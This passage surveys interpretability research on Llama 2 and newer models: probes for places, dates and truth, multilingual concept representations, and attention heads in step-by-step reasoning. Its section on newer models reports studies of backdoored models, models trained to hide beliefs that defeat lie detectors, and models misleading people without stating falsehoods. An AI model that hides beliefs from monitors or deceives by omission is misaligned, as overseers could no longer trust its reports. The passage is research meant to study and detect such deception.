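To test this, they trained probes on data that left out every place in one country, then tested them on those places. A probe that relied on country features would have no useful weight for the omitted country. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They measured the error for each name as the share of other names whose predictions fell closer to its true position than its own prediction did, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

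In the 70B model, leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubled the average error, from 0.071 to 0.164, but this was still far better than chance. Leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not much better than guessing. Leaving out a century made almost no difference (0.115 to 0.119). Plots of the missing countries show that the probes tended to place them in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance.

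Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned features with a geographic structure and that the probe memorises how to convert them into coordinates. Features for overlapping regions might also explain the results, though features for individual countries can't. If the model had a feature for Southeast Asia, a probe could learn that feature's weight from Thailand and Vietnam and then place Cambodia roughly correctly. Features for overlapping historical periods could similarly explain the results for dates.

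Later work suggests that a single straight direction is too simple a picture. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses the data on US places and on songs, films and books, with Llama 2 7B at layer 16. Its probe searches for smooth functions of the date that a linear probe can predict, rather than assuming that the year itself varies along a line. It finds several such functions, so works from successive years trace out a curve in activation space, and a probe for the year alone captures only one projection of that curve.

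### A classifier for true and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether a classifier could use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones across topics such as cities, animals and companies. They used 6,084 sentences on six topics, most of them made from tables. A true sentence paired an item with its own entry ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one paired it with another item's entry ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). Their classifier, SAPLMA, is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it can pick up patterns that a linear probe can't. They trained it on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth.

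On Llama 2 7B, accuracy averaged 71% using activations from the last layer and 83% using those from layer 16, the earliest layer tested. Accuracy at layer 16 ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The best average on OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model of similar size, was 71%.

These numbers support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Llama 2 only read sentences that people or other programs had written, so it had no chance to lie. Azaria and Mitchell tested only OPT-6.7b on sentences it had generated itself. The classifier's accuracy on these was between 56% and 64%, or at most 71% after they adjusted the cut-off. Their comparisons with prompting also used OPT-6.7b, which scored about 54% when they showed it a few labelled sentences and asked it to judge another. The results therefore don't show whether Llama 2 7B's activations reveal facts that its answers don't.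 Researchers still use the classifier as a baseline. For example, *LUMOS* (2026) uses a version adapted to multiple-choice questions.

### The difference of means

A classifier of this kind might instead detect something that usually accompanies truth, most obviously probability. A model trained on real text should assign a higher probability to "Paris is in France" than to "Paris is in Japan". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed their datasets to separate truth from probability.

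Each of their main datasets follows a fixed template, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" or "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". They chose statements that the models were very likely to understand. They sampled the countries in false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They also added versions with "not" and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". Another dataset, "likely", contains ordinary text instead of true and false statements, and its final token is either the most likely or the 100th most likely continuation. A probe trained on this dataset learns to detect probable text.

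Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose where to train their probes. The corrupted prompt gave two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and the clean prompt named Toronto instead. They replaced residual-stream vectors in the corrupted run with their values from the clean run. In the 13B model, the replacements that moved the answer towards TRUE fell into three groups: at the city's name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the last position, where the output layer already gives "true" or "false". They trained their probes on the second group, at layer 15 in the 13B, because it comes after the model has read the whole statement and before it answers. The 7B showed the same pattern. The 70B showed it for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations, so where to read truth from depends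 on the kind of statement.

Their probe is simpler than logistic regression. It subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the result as its direction:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

This is the difference-of-means probe, which they call a mass-mean probe. An invented example in two dimensions shows how it can differ from logistic regression. Suppose truth adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation for a true statement and subtracts it for a false one. An unrelated feature, perhaps the length of the sentence, adds some multiple $f$ of $(1, 1)$. Then

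$$x = \pm(1, 0) + f\,(1, 1)$$

If the unrelated feature $f$ has the same average for true and false statements, it cancels in the difference of means, which is $(2, 0)$, the direction that represents truth. But the score along that direction is proportional to $\pm 1 + f$, so a large $f$ causes classification errors. Logistic regression avoids these errors by choosing a direction close to $(1, -1)$, where $f$ cancels and the score is exactly $\pm 1$. This direction is bad for editing, however, because adding $(1, -1)$ to an activation also changes the unrelated feature. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the difference of means, $\theta$, as their estimate of the truth direction, but classify with the score $\theta \cdot \Sigma^{-1} x$ when the test data resemble the training data. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations $x$ within each class.

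The probes transferred well between topics in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy with every training technique Marks and Tegmark used. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets increased with model size, and the difference-of-means probe was weaker than the others only in the 7B. Probes trained on the "likely" dataset did well on datasets where true statements were also probable but worse than chance on some where they weren't, so probability can't account for everything the truth probes detect.

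Marks and Tegmark also plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. For comparisons of numbers, the 7B's activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". In the 13B, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B, the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark argue from this that larger models represent more abstract concepts, with something like truth appearing only at sufficient scale. The comparison covers only three models, and the 70B also differs in its attention design, but the results at each step in size fit this argument.

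### Why the word "not" breaks a truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was trained almost entirely on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that it failed to generalise in very basic ways, including to statements with "not". According to their post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they used LLaMA 30b, a model from the LLaMA 1 family. Marks and Tegmark found the same weakness in probes trained on Llama 2.

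A probe can fail in this way even if it is trained well. In affirmative statements, truth coincides with association, because the true ones link terms that belong together, such as "Paris" and "France". Adding "not" reverses the relation, so "The city of Paris is not in France" links the same terms but is false. The reversal is strong in the 70B model's probabilities, where the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations, and 0.95 for Spanish translations and −0.89 for their negations. If the training data contain only affirmative statements, a probe can fit them by tracking either truth or association.

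Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, give this a precise form. They approximate the activation for a statement on a given topic as

$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues estimate both by least squares.

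The formula shows what goes wrong. Between false and true affirmative statements, the activation changes by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. Between false and true negated statements, it changes by $2(t_G - t_P)$. The probe's score on negated statements then changes in proportion to

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

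If the two vectors are equally long, this is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe gets them backwards. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

The same formula fits what Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were then at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. In the formula, this means $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$ in early layers and shorter in later ones, as if the model computes association first and truth later.

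Bürger and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B chat at layer 14, though their abstract calls it just "LLaMA2-13B". They found the same two-dimensional pattern there as in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the source of their main figures. In Llama 3, $t_G$ also separated true from false when they joined statements with "and" or "or" or translated them into German. Their full classifier scored 93.9% on topics left out of its training, against 94.6% for logistic regression trained on the same balanced data, so most of the benefit seems to come from including negated statements.

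The classifier had a clearer advantage on role-play scenarios, again in Llama 3 8B. In one, an estate agent with a sales target has to answer a question about termites. The classifier correctly labelled 93.8% of the replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful, compared with 79% for logistic regression. These clear cases made up 104 of the 208 replies. On the 18 lies that Bürger and colleagues considered ambiguous, the classifier's accuracy was 59%.

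Handling negation doesn't show what the general direction represents. Marks and Tegmark point out that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" using their simple statements. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) adds a coherence requirement. If a probe reads what the model treats as true, its output for a claim should be consistent with the premises before it, including when those premises are negated.

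### Readable and used information

These accuracies measure what a probe can read. To test whether the model uses this information, Marks and Tegmark changed activations along their truth directions in the 13B and 70B models. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's measure, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Then they gave the model two labelled Spanish translations and a third to judge, and added the direction to the vectors in the middle group while the model read a false statement. The table gives the effect on $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, normalised like a patching effect, so 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. They also ran the reverse test, subtracting the direction while the model read true statements.

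| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
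| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| "Likely" text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from cities changed most of the 13B model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary, which is hard to explain unless the model uses something the two topics share. The table also shows that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. Logistic regression trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish statements in the 13B model with over 95% accuracy, but adding its direction moved the model only 7% of the way from FALSE to TRUE.

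The bottom row casts doubt on the claim that the shared feature is truth. The difference-of-means direction from "likely" text had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B, although that text contained no true or false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because nearly all the true Spanish translations are also the probable ones. Negated statements would therefore be a better test of whether the model uses truth or plausibility, since the two differ there. The prompt also asks the model to judge whether a statement is true, so the experiment shows that the model uses the direction for that task, but not whether it uses it when writing ordinary text.

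There is less evidence for places and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose input or output weights pointed in directions similar to their probe directions, then changed those neurons in the 7B model. They didn't add the probe directions themselves to the activations. One of the neurons, neuron 3610 in layer 19, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed it at different values while the model completed "was written in 19" for a famous song, film and book, the most probable decade changed in all three cases.

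Gurnee and Tegmark also set single neurons to zero and listed the ten passages where the model's prediction worsened most. For one space neuron, the largest effect was in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". The loss on that word rose by 1.97, so its probability fell to about a seventh of its former value. These examples show that particular neurons matter in relevant contexts. However, they are the most extreme cases from a large body of text, and setting a neuron to zero can disturb a model in unrelated ways. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that the model uses its coordinates as part of a larger model of the world.

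Information can also be present in the activations when the model's output contradicts it. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) studied this with a Tulu 2 model, a chat-tuned descendant of Llama 2. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method reads out the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It first probes each token for what it refers to, then determines which tokens belong together. The second step is essential because the names and jobs alone would be the same if Greg were the physicist and Laura the nurse.

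Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, and the probes still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. The researchers then tested three situations in which the model's answers misrepresent the text: hidden instructions in the prompt, a backdoor (a trigger that training has tied to wrong answers), and gender bias. The decoded propositions stayed faithful to the text even when the answers didn't. The method covers only a fixed list of properties, but within that list it shows directly that a probe can read information that the model's answer doesn't reflect.

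In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) question whether a gap between a probe and a model's answers means that the model is lying, since the two can disagree for other reasons. One possible reason is that the researcher has fitted the probe to labelled examples of the task but has not trained the model on them.

### Truth and deception probes on newer models

Most of the Llama 2 probes read a single statement just after it ends. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) tested linear probes on longer conversations where the false statement comes earlier. Probes trained on single statements or short conversations did very poorly. Ending every conversation with the same sentence, which asked the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation, improved the results considerably. The information was apparently still available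 somewhere, but the probes couldn't read it at the last position until the text prompted the model to consider it.

A model's activations may also differ between lies it tells for different reasons. Researchers at Anthropic, reviewing earlier work in 2026, cite *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues in which detectors failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. One possible reason they consider is that the detectors, like Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, were trained on lies written for the model instead of lies it produced itself. Truth probes on chat models can even give reversed results when the prompt instructs the model to lie.

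The largest comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Two detectors were activation probes, one used the model's output probabilities, and one was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. When a prompt gave the model a motive to lie, all four worked better on more capable models, as Marks and Tegmark saw between 7B and 70B. AISI also trained 13 models to hide beliefs and confirmed from their written reasoning that the models held those beliefs. Both activation probes and the probability-based detector were much less accurate on these models. Good results on prompted lies are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a model that has learned to conceal something.

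Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that involves no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without stating anything false. For example, an estate agent asked about termites might truthfully answer "The last inspection found nothing" without mentioning that it took place ten years ago.

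## Does Llama 2 work in English when asked in another language?

About 90% of Llama 2's training text is English. German makes up 0.17% and Chinese makes up 0.13%, which is still 2.6 billion tokens. The models can translate simple words from French to Chinese, and Feng and colleagues could read the same facts from a Llama 2 descendant when the text was in Spanish. One possible explanation is that the models translate everything into English, process it in English and translate the answer at the end. Another is that their middle layers represent meanings that don't belong to any one language.

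### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for English in Llama 2's intermediate vectors using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to those vectors. The lens returns tokens, many of which, such as "an", occur in several languages, so the researchers needed prompts with one obvious next word that belongs to only one language. They searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translation is also a single token, and used 139 of them, mostly nouns. For German, French and Russian, they translated these words and dropped any translation that began with the same token as the English word.

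They gave the models three tasks:

- **Translation:** The prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" with the Chinese left blank. The answer is "花" (flower).
- **Repetition:** The format is the same, but both words in each pair are Chinese, so the model only has to copy.
- **Fill-in:** After two solved examples, the model gets a description in the target language of, for example, something that people give as a gift and find in gardens, and has to name it.

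At each layer, the researchers recorded the probability of the correct word and of its English translation. On the translation and fill-in tasks, the 7B, 13B and 70B models showed the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word "花" nor its English translation "flower" had any noticeable probability. Around the middle layer, the English word's probability rose sharply. It then fell as the Chinese word's probability grew, slowly at first and then steeply in the last five layers. In the translation task, the word in the input language had no probability at any layer.

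The repetition task gave a weaker effect. The English word still became likely first for German, French and Russian, but the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of its English translation or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer causes this difference. All the Chinese words in this task are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. The model seems to rely less on English when it has a token for the whole word.

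For translation into Chinese with the 70B model, they divide the layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's output | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, and the first phase is close to that, so the lens shows almost nothing there. In the second phase, the entropy is about that of a choice between two to four equally likely tokens. Token energy, the third column, measures how closely a vector lines up with the output layer's token vectors, and it matters for interpreting the English words.

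### Translated words or shared concepts?

The lens would show English if the model translated "fleur" into "flower" before translating it into Chinese, but it could also show English if the model never represented the English word. The output layer scores each token by taking the dot product of the residual-stream vector with that token's vector. Suppose the middle layers hold a concept of a flower that is common to all languages, and the vector for "flower" is slightly closer to it than the vector for "花". If the scores are 12 and 9, the softmax makes the English word $e^{3} \approx 20$ times as probable, so a modest difference in closeness would look like a model working almost entirely in English.

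Wendler and colleagues favour this second reading, partly because of token energy. For a vector $h$, token vectors $u_t$ and a vocabulary of $v$ tokens, they define it by

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

The numerator measures how closely $h$ lines up with the token vectors on average. The denominator measures the same thing for the token vectors among themselves, so a typical token would score about 100%. Vectors in the English phase score only about 20%. Most of what they contain therefore lies in directions that barely affect the next token, and could represent a concept richer than any word. The paper concludes that the model works in concepts, and that these are biased towards English because it saw much more English in training.

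Low token energy doesn't rule out the first reading, because a vector that held the English word "flower" along with a lot of information about the prompt would also have low token energy. To test whether later layers use a shared concept, researchers have to change the vectors.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this by activation patching in Llama 2 7B. In one of their examples, the source prompt asks for "book" to be translated from German to Italian, and the target prompt asks for "lemon" to be translated from French to Chinese. The two prompts share neither a concept nor a language. The experiment has four steps:

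1. The model reads the source prompt, which gives five example translations and then "Buch" with the Italian left blank. The software saves the residual-stream vector at the last position after every layer.
2. The model reads the target prompt, which gives five French–Chinese examples and then "citron" with the Chinese left blank.
3. At one layer, the software overwrites the vector at the target prompt's last position with the one saved from the source prompt.
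4. The later layers run as usual, and the researchers add up the probabilities of the tokens that could start each possible answer.

They repeated this for every layer and for 200 pairs of prompts. Counting the layers from 0 to 31, the answer changed twice:

| Layer patched | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian ("limone") |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian ("libro") |

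Patching an early layer doesn't change the answer, because the vector at the last position doesn't yet contain anything specific to the translation, and later layers get that information from the target prompt. By layer 12, the vector encodes Italian as the output language, and later layers don't change this. They still get the concept from the target prompt, so the answer is the Italian word for lemon. From about layer 16, the vector also encodes the concept, so the patch replaces both. The model thus determines the output language at an earlier layer than the concept.

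This order may be specific to translation. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when multilingual models recalled facts.

The result fits a model that stores language and concept separately, but it also fits one in which every concept is tied to a language. In the second kind, "Buch" and "livre" would have separate representations, and translation would require a different procedure for each pair of languages. To find out which kind Llama 2 is, the researchers moved the patch from the last position to the word being translated. They overwrote the vectors at the last token of "citron" with those from "Buch", at one layer and every layer after it. When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so the patch had changed the concept without changing the output language.

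For the decisive test, they averaged the vectors for "book" from five source prompts with different languages. If each vector $x_i$ is the sum of a shared concept $c$ and a language part $\ell_i$, then

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} x_i = c + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \ell_i$$

Averaging the model's representations over prompts with different language pairs keeps the concept while blurring the languages. This averaging raised the probability of the Chinese word for "book". If each language had its own unrelated representation of a book, the average would be a meaningless mixture and translation should get worse. Averaging over prompts with different examples but the same language pair gave no such increase, so the gain came from mixing languages.

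The test has two weaknesses. One of the five input languages was Chinese, so the average included a vector from the word the model had to produce. More importantly, a model that translated everything into English would also pass. If it turned "Buch", "boek" and "libro" into a representation of the English word "book", their vectors would be similar and the average would work just as well. The experiment is good evidence that languages share a representation of simple concepts, but it doesn't show how closely that representation is tied to English.

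The averaged vectors also work outside translation. When Dumas and colleagues inserted them into a prompt for a dictionary definition, Llama 2 7B's definitions were about as close to the reference definitions as when it was given the word normally, or closer. An earlier workshop version, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), reports the same translation results for Llama 2 70B and three 7B or 8B models from other families or generations. The later version adds Gemma 2 2B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

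### Neurons that respond to particular languages

If the middle layers work with shared concepts, the parts of the network that handle individual languages should lie mainly near the input and the output. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, searched for such parts among the MLP neurons of Llama 2. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through the models and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that its value after the non-linear function was above zero. With $p_k$ for the share of tokens in language $k$ that activate a neuron, they computed

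$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other six languages scores 0.75, while one that is equally active in all seven scores 1.95, the maximum. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. To exclude rarely active neurons, they also required a high activation rate in at least one language (over 51.5% of tokens in the 70B model).

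Tang and colleagues identified about 23,000 of the 70B model's 2.29 million neurons as language-specific. About 7,000 were in the second layer, nearly a quarter of that layer's neurons. Layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and the last four had over 1,000 each. This fits the idea that the middle layers mostly use the same components for every language. Tang and colleagues also found that the vectors for translations of the same text were most similar in the layers with the fewest language-specific neurons.

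English had only 836 language-specific neurons, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each other language. One proposed explanation is that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. But the selection method could also produce this result. If the model used its English neurons to process French and Japanese, those neurons would be active in all three languages and would not count as specific to English. The low number is therefore not evidence against an English pivot.

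To test what the neurons do, the researchers set one language's neurons to zero and had the 70B model answer open questions. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The last column shows which other language's neurons lowered the scores most when set to zero.

| Language of the questions | Unchanged | Random neurons off | Its own neurons off | Worst result with another language's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
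| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Switching off a language's own neurons always did the most harm to that language. Switching off random neurons did little, which makes it less likely that the usual side effects of zero ablation explain the whole result. With the neurons for Simplified Chinese off, the model answered a question about climbing Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English. But "language-specific" is too strong a name for many of these neurons. The Spanish neurons matter almost as much for French as the French ones do, and Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders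 Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method can count one neuron as specific to several languages.

Tang and colleagues also raised the neurons' activations to their average for the language of the question. This largely stopped Llama 2 70B from answering in the wrong language, which it often does otherwise. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. Answer quality changed much less, and for Vietnamese it fell slightly, from 3.70 to 3.57. The neurons seem to affect which language the model writes in more than how well it answers.

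### Other training mixes and newer models

If the middle layers favour English only because English dominates the training data, a different mix of languages should change what the logit lens shows. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13B models on tasks like Wendler and colleagues'. When Llama 2 produced Japanese, the logit lens showed English in its middle layers. Swallow, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 100 billion tokens of mostly Japanese text, showed both English and Japanese there. LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal amounts of the two languages, showed almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or filled in Japanese sentences.

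LLM-jp's middle layers also favoured English when it worked with French words and Japanese when it worked with Chinese ones. This kind of network therefore does not have to favour English internally, and a model can have more than one dominant language. The preference may also affect content. On a small set of questions whose answers differ between cultures, Zhong and colleagues found that the middle layers first leaned towards the culture of the internal language and later moved towards that of the target language.

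*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes the strongest case that models work in English. Four models newer than Llama 2 wrote whole sentences, and the paper checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual of the four. In Llama 3.1 and Aya, this happened often for nouns and verbs but seldom for words such as "the" or "and". A model that translated whole sentences from English would presumably produce these words in English too, so the pattern suggests that English comes in through the meaning of individual words.

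Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic by adding vectors computed from sentences about it. Vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers take this to mean that the models choose the words in English, since a neutral space should favour no language. However, a model trained mostly on English may represent a topic more clearly when it reads English. English sentences would then give a better estimate of a concept shared across languages, so the result also fits shared concepts that are biased towards English.

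Larger models may rely less on the shared space. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages and used the logit lens to compare the answer options in the original language with their English translations. The smaller models favoured English in the middle layers, but in Gemma 2 27B the original language overtook English from layer 22. In Llama 2, by contrast, the English phase appeared at all three sizes. The prompts listed the options in the original language, so copying may have raised their probability, but copying could explain the difference between model sizes only if it were stronger in larger models.

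Models that stayed closer to English tended to give more accurate and more consistent answers across languages. Lim and colleagues tested this link by adding a vector that pointed from the original language to English. Adding the vector made Gemma 2 2B more accurate, though larger models improved less. Subtracting it made Gemma 2 2B less accurate.

Reasoning models also differ in whether and how early they shift to English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applies the logit lens to the first word of written reasoning in Qwen-3, CAT-Thinking and a reasoning model also named Swallow. Qwen-3 shifts to English earlier than the other two. Swallow and CAT-Thinking look similar until the last few layers, where Swallow shifts towards English and CAT-Thinking shifts away from it. The study treats these readings as suggestive because they don't show what causes the difference.

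Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the patching experiment with a better design on EuroLLM 1.7B, a model whose training data were at most half English. They left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average, so the average could not contain the answer. They also required the whole word to be correct, not just its first token. For most language pairs, the model still produced the new concept at least as accurately as it normally translated it. This was already true early in training.

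Their control helps show whether the shared representation is English. They replaced the averaged vectors with vectors from a prompt that only copied an English word. If the model stored concepts as English words, these vectors should have worked best. They did at first when the output language was English, but when it was Chinese or Russian, they worked no better than the average of other languages and sometimes worse. The comparison isn't quite even, since the average draws on dozens of language pairs and the English vectors on only one. But in Llama 2 7B, averaging within a single language pair didn't improve results, so the number of prompts alone may not explain the difference.

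Körner and colleagues also read the answers and found that averaging doesn't always improve translation itself. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model normally gave "avocado", but with the averaged vector it gave "attorney", the answer in the test set, because the other languages have separate words for the two meanings. Some of the improvement in Llama 2 could have the same cause. That would still require a representation that the languages share, but the average would have changed which concept the model translated.

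## How does Llama 2 combine facts and reason in steps?

Many questions take several steps to answer. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model first has to work out who the singer is. It can write out the intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, or it can combine the facts in one forward pass without writing out the steps. Researchers have studied Llama 2's internal computations in both cases.

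### Ten steps about invented creatures

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied written reasoning in Llama 2 7B. They used PrOntoQA, a collection of logic puzzles about made-up creatures. In one puzzle, the premises are "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus", and the model must work out whether Max is bright.

Because the puzzles use invented words such as "lempus", the model can't have learned the facts in training and has to take every one from the prompt. This should reduce the role of the MLP layers, where models seem to store much of their factual knowledge, and make the model rely mostly on its attention heads. The puzzles also have a fixed solution path, so researchers can study each step separately.

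Six solved examples before each puzzle showed the model what format to use. Dutta and colleagues then split its answer into ten predictions, or subtasks:

| Subtask | Text just before the prediction | Next word | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (end of the prompt) | Max | Decision |
| 1 | Max is | lempus | Copying |
| 2 | Max is lempus. | Lempuses | Decision |
| 3 | Lempuses are | tumpuses | Copying |
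| 4 | Lempuses are tumpuses. | Max | Decision |
| 5 | Max is | tumpus | Induction |
| 6 | Max is tumpus. | Tumpuses | Decision |
| 7 | Tumpuses are | bright | Copying |
| 8 | Tumpuses are bright. | Max | Decision |
| 9 | Max is | bright | Induction |

In a decision, the model chooses which statement to write next. Induction here means concluding "A is C" from "A is B" and "B is C", which a logician would call deduction.

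Llama 2 7B got every step and the final verdict right in only 35.9% of the puzzles with invented words, compared with 52.5% of the puzzles that used real words in false statements, such as vertebrates being carnivores. The experiments that removed attention heads covered only predictions that the full model gets right, so they help explain how the model succeeds but not why it fails so often.

### Scoring and removing attention heads

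Dutta and colleagues scored every head for each kind of subtask. For copying, the score is simply how much attention the head pays to the word that the model has to copy. For decisions and induction, they used a form of activation patching. The induction prompt has the form "A is B. B is C. A is", and the test runs as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record its output probabilities.
2. At one position $l$, replace the outputs of all the heads with their averages over other puzzles, and measure how far the output probabilities move. Call this distance $D_{\text{ref}}^{l}$.
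3. Restore the output of one head $h$ and measure the distance again, which gives $D_{\text{patched}}^{l}(h)$.

The head's score is the share of the damage that restoring it repairs, averaged over three positions (both occurrences of B, and C):

$$\mu(h) = \text{mean}_l\; \frac{D_{\text{ref}}^{l} - D_{\text{patched}}^{l}(h)}{D_{\text{ref}}^{l}}$$

Most of the important heads mattered for deciding, copying and induction alike, so the results didn't support the idea that the model has a separate circuit for each. Choosing heads by their induction score also gave the smallest set that could carry out all ten subtasks. Dutta and colleagues suggest that induction includes the other two skills. To infer "A is C", the model has to pass information along the chain from A to B to C, find the matching place earlier in the text and copy the word there. Researchers had already found heads that do this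 matching and copying, known as induction heads, in smaller models.

Using this score, they could cut the model to about 400 of its 1,024 heads and keep over 90% of its original accuracy. The number depends on the subtask. Subtask 9 needed only 361 heads, perhaps because the question already contains the word "bright". The opening decision and subtask 5, where the model has to make an inference that the question doesn't suggest, each needed 549.

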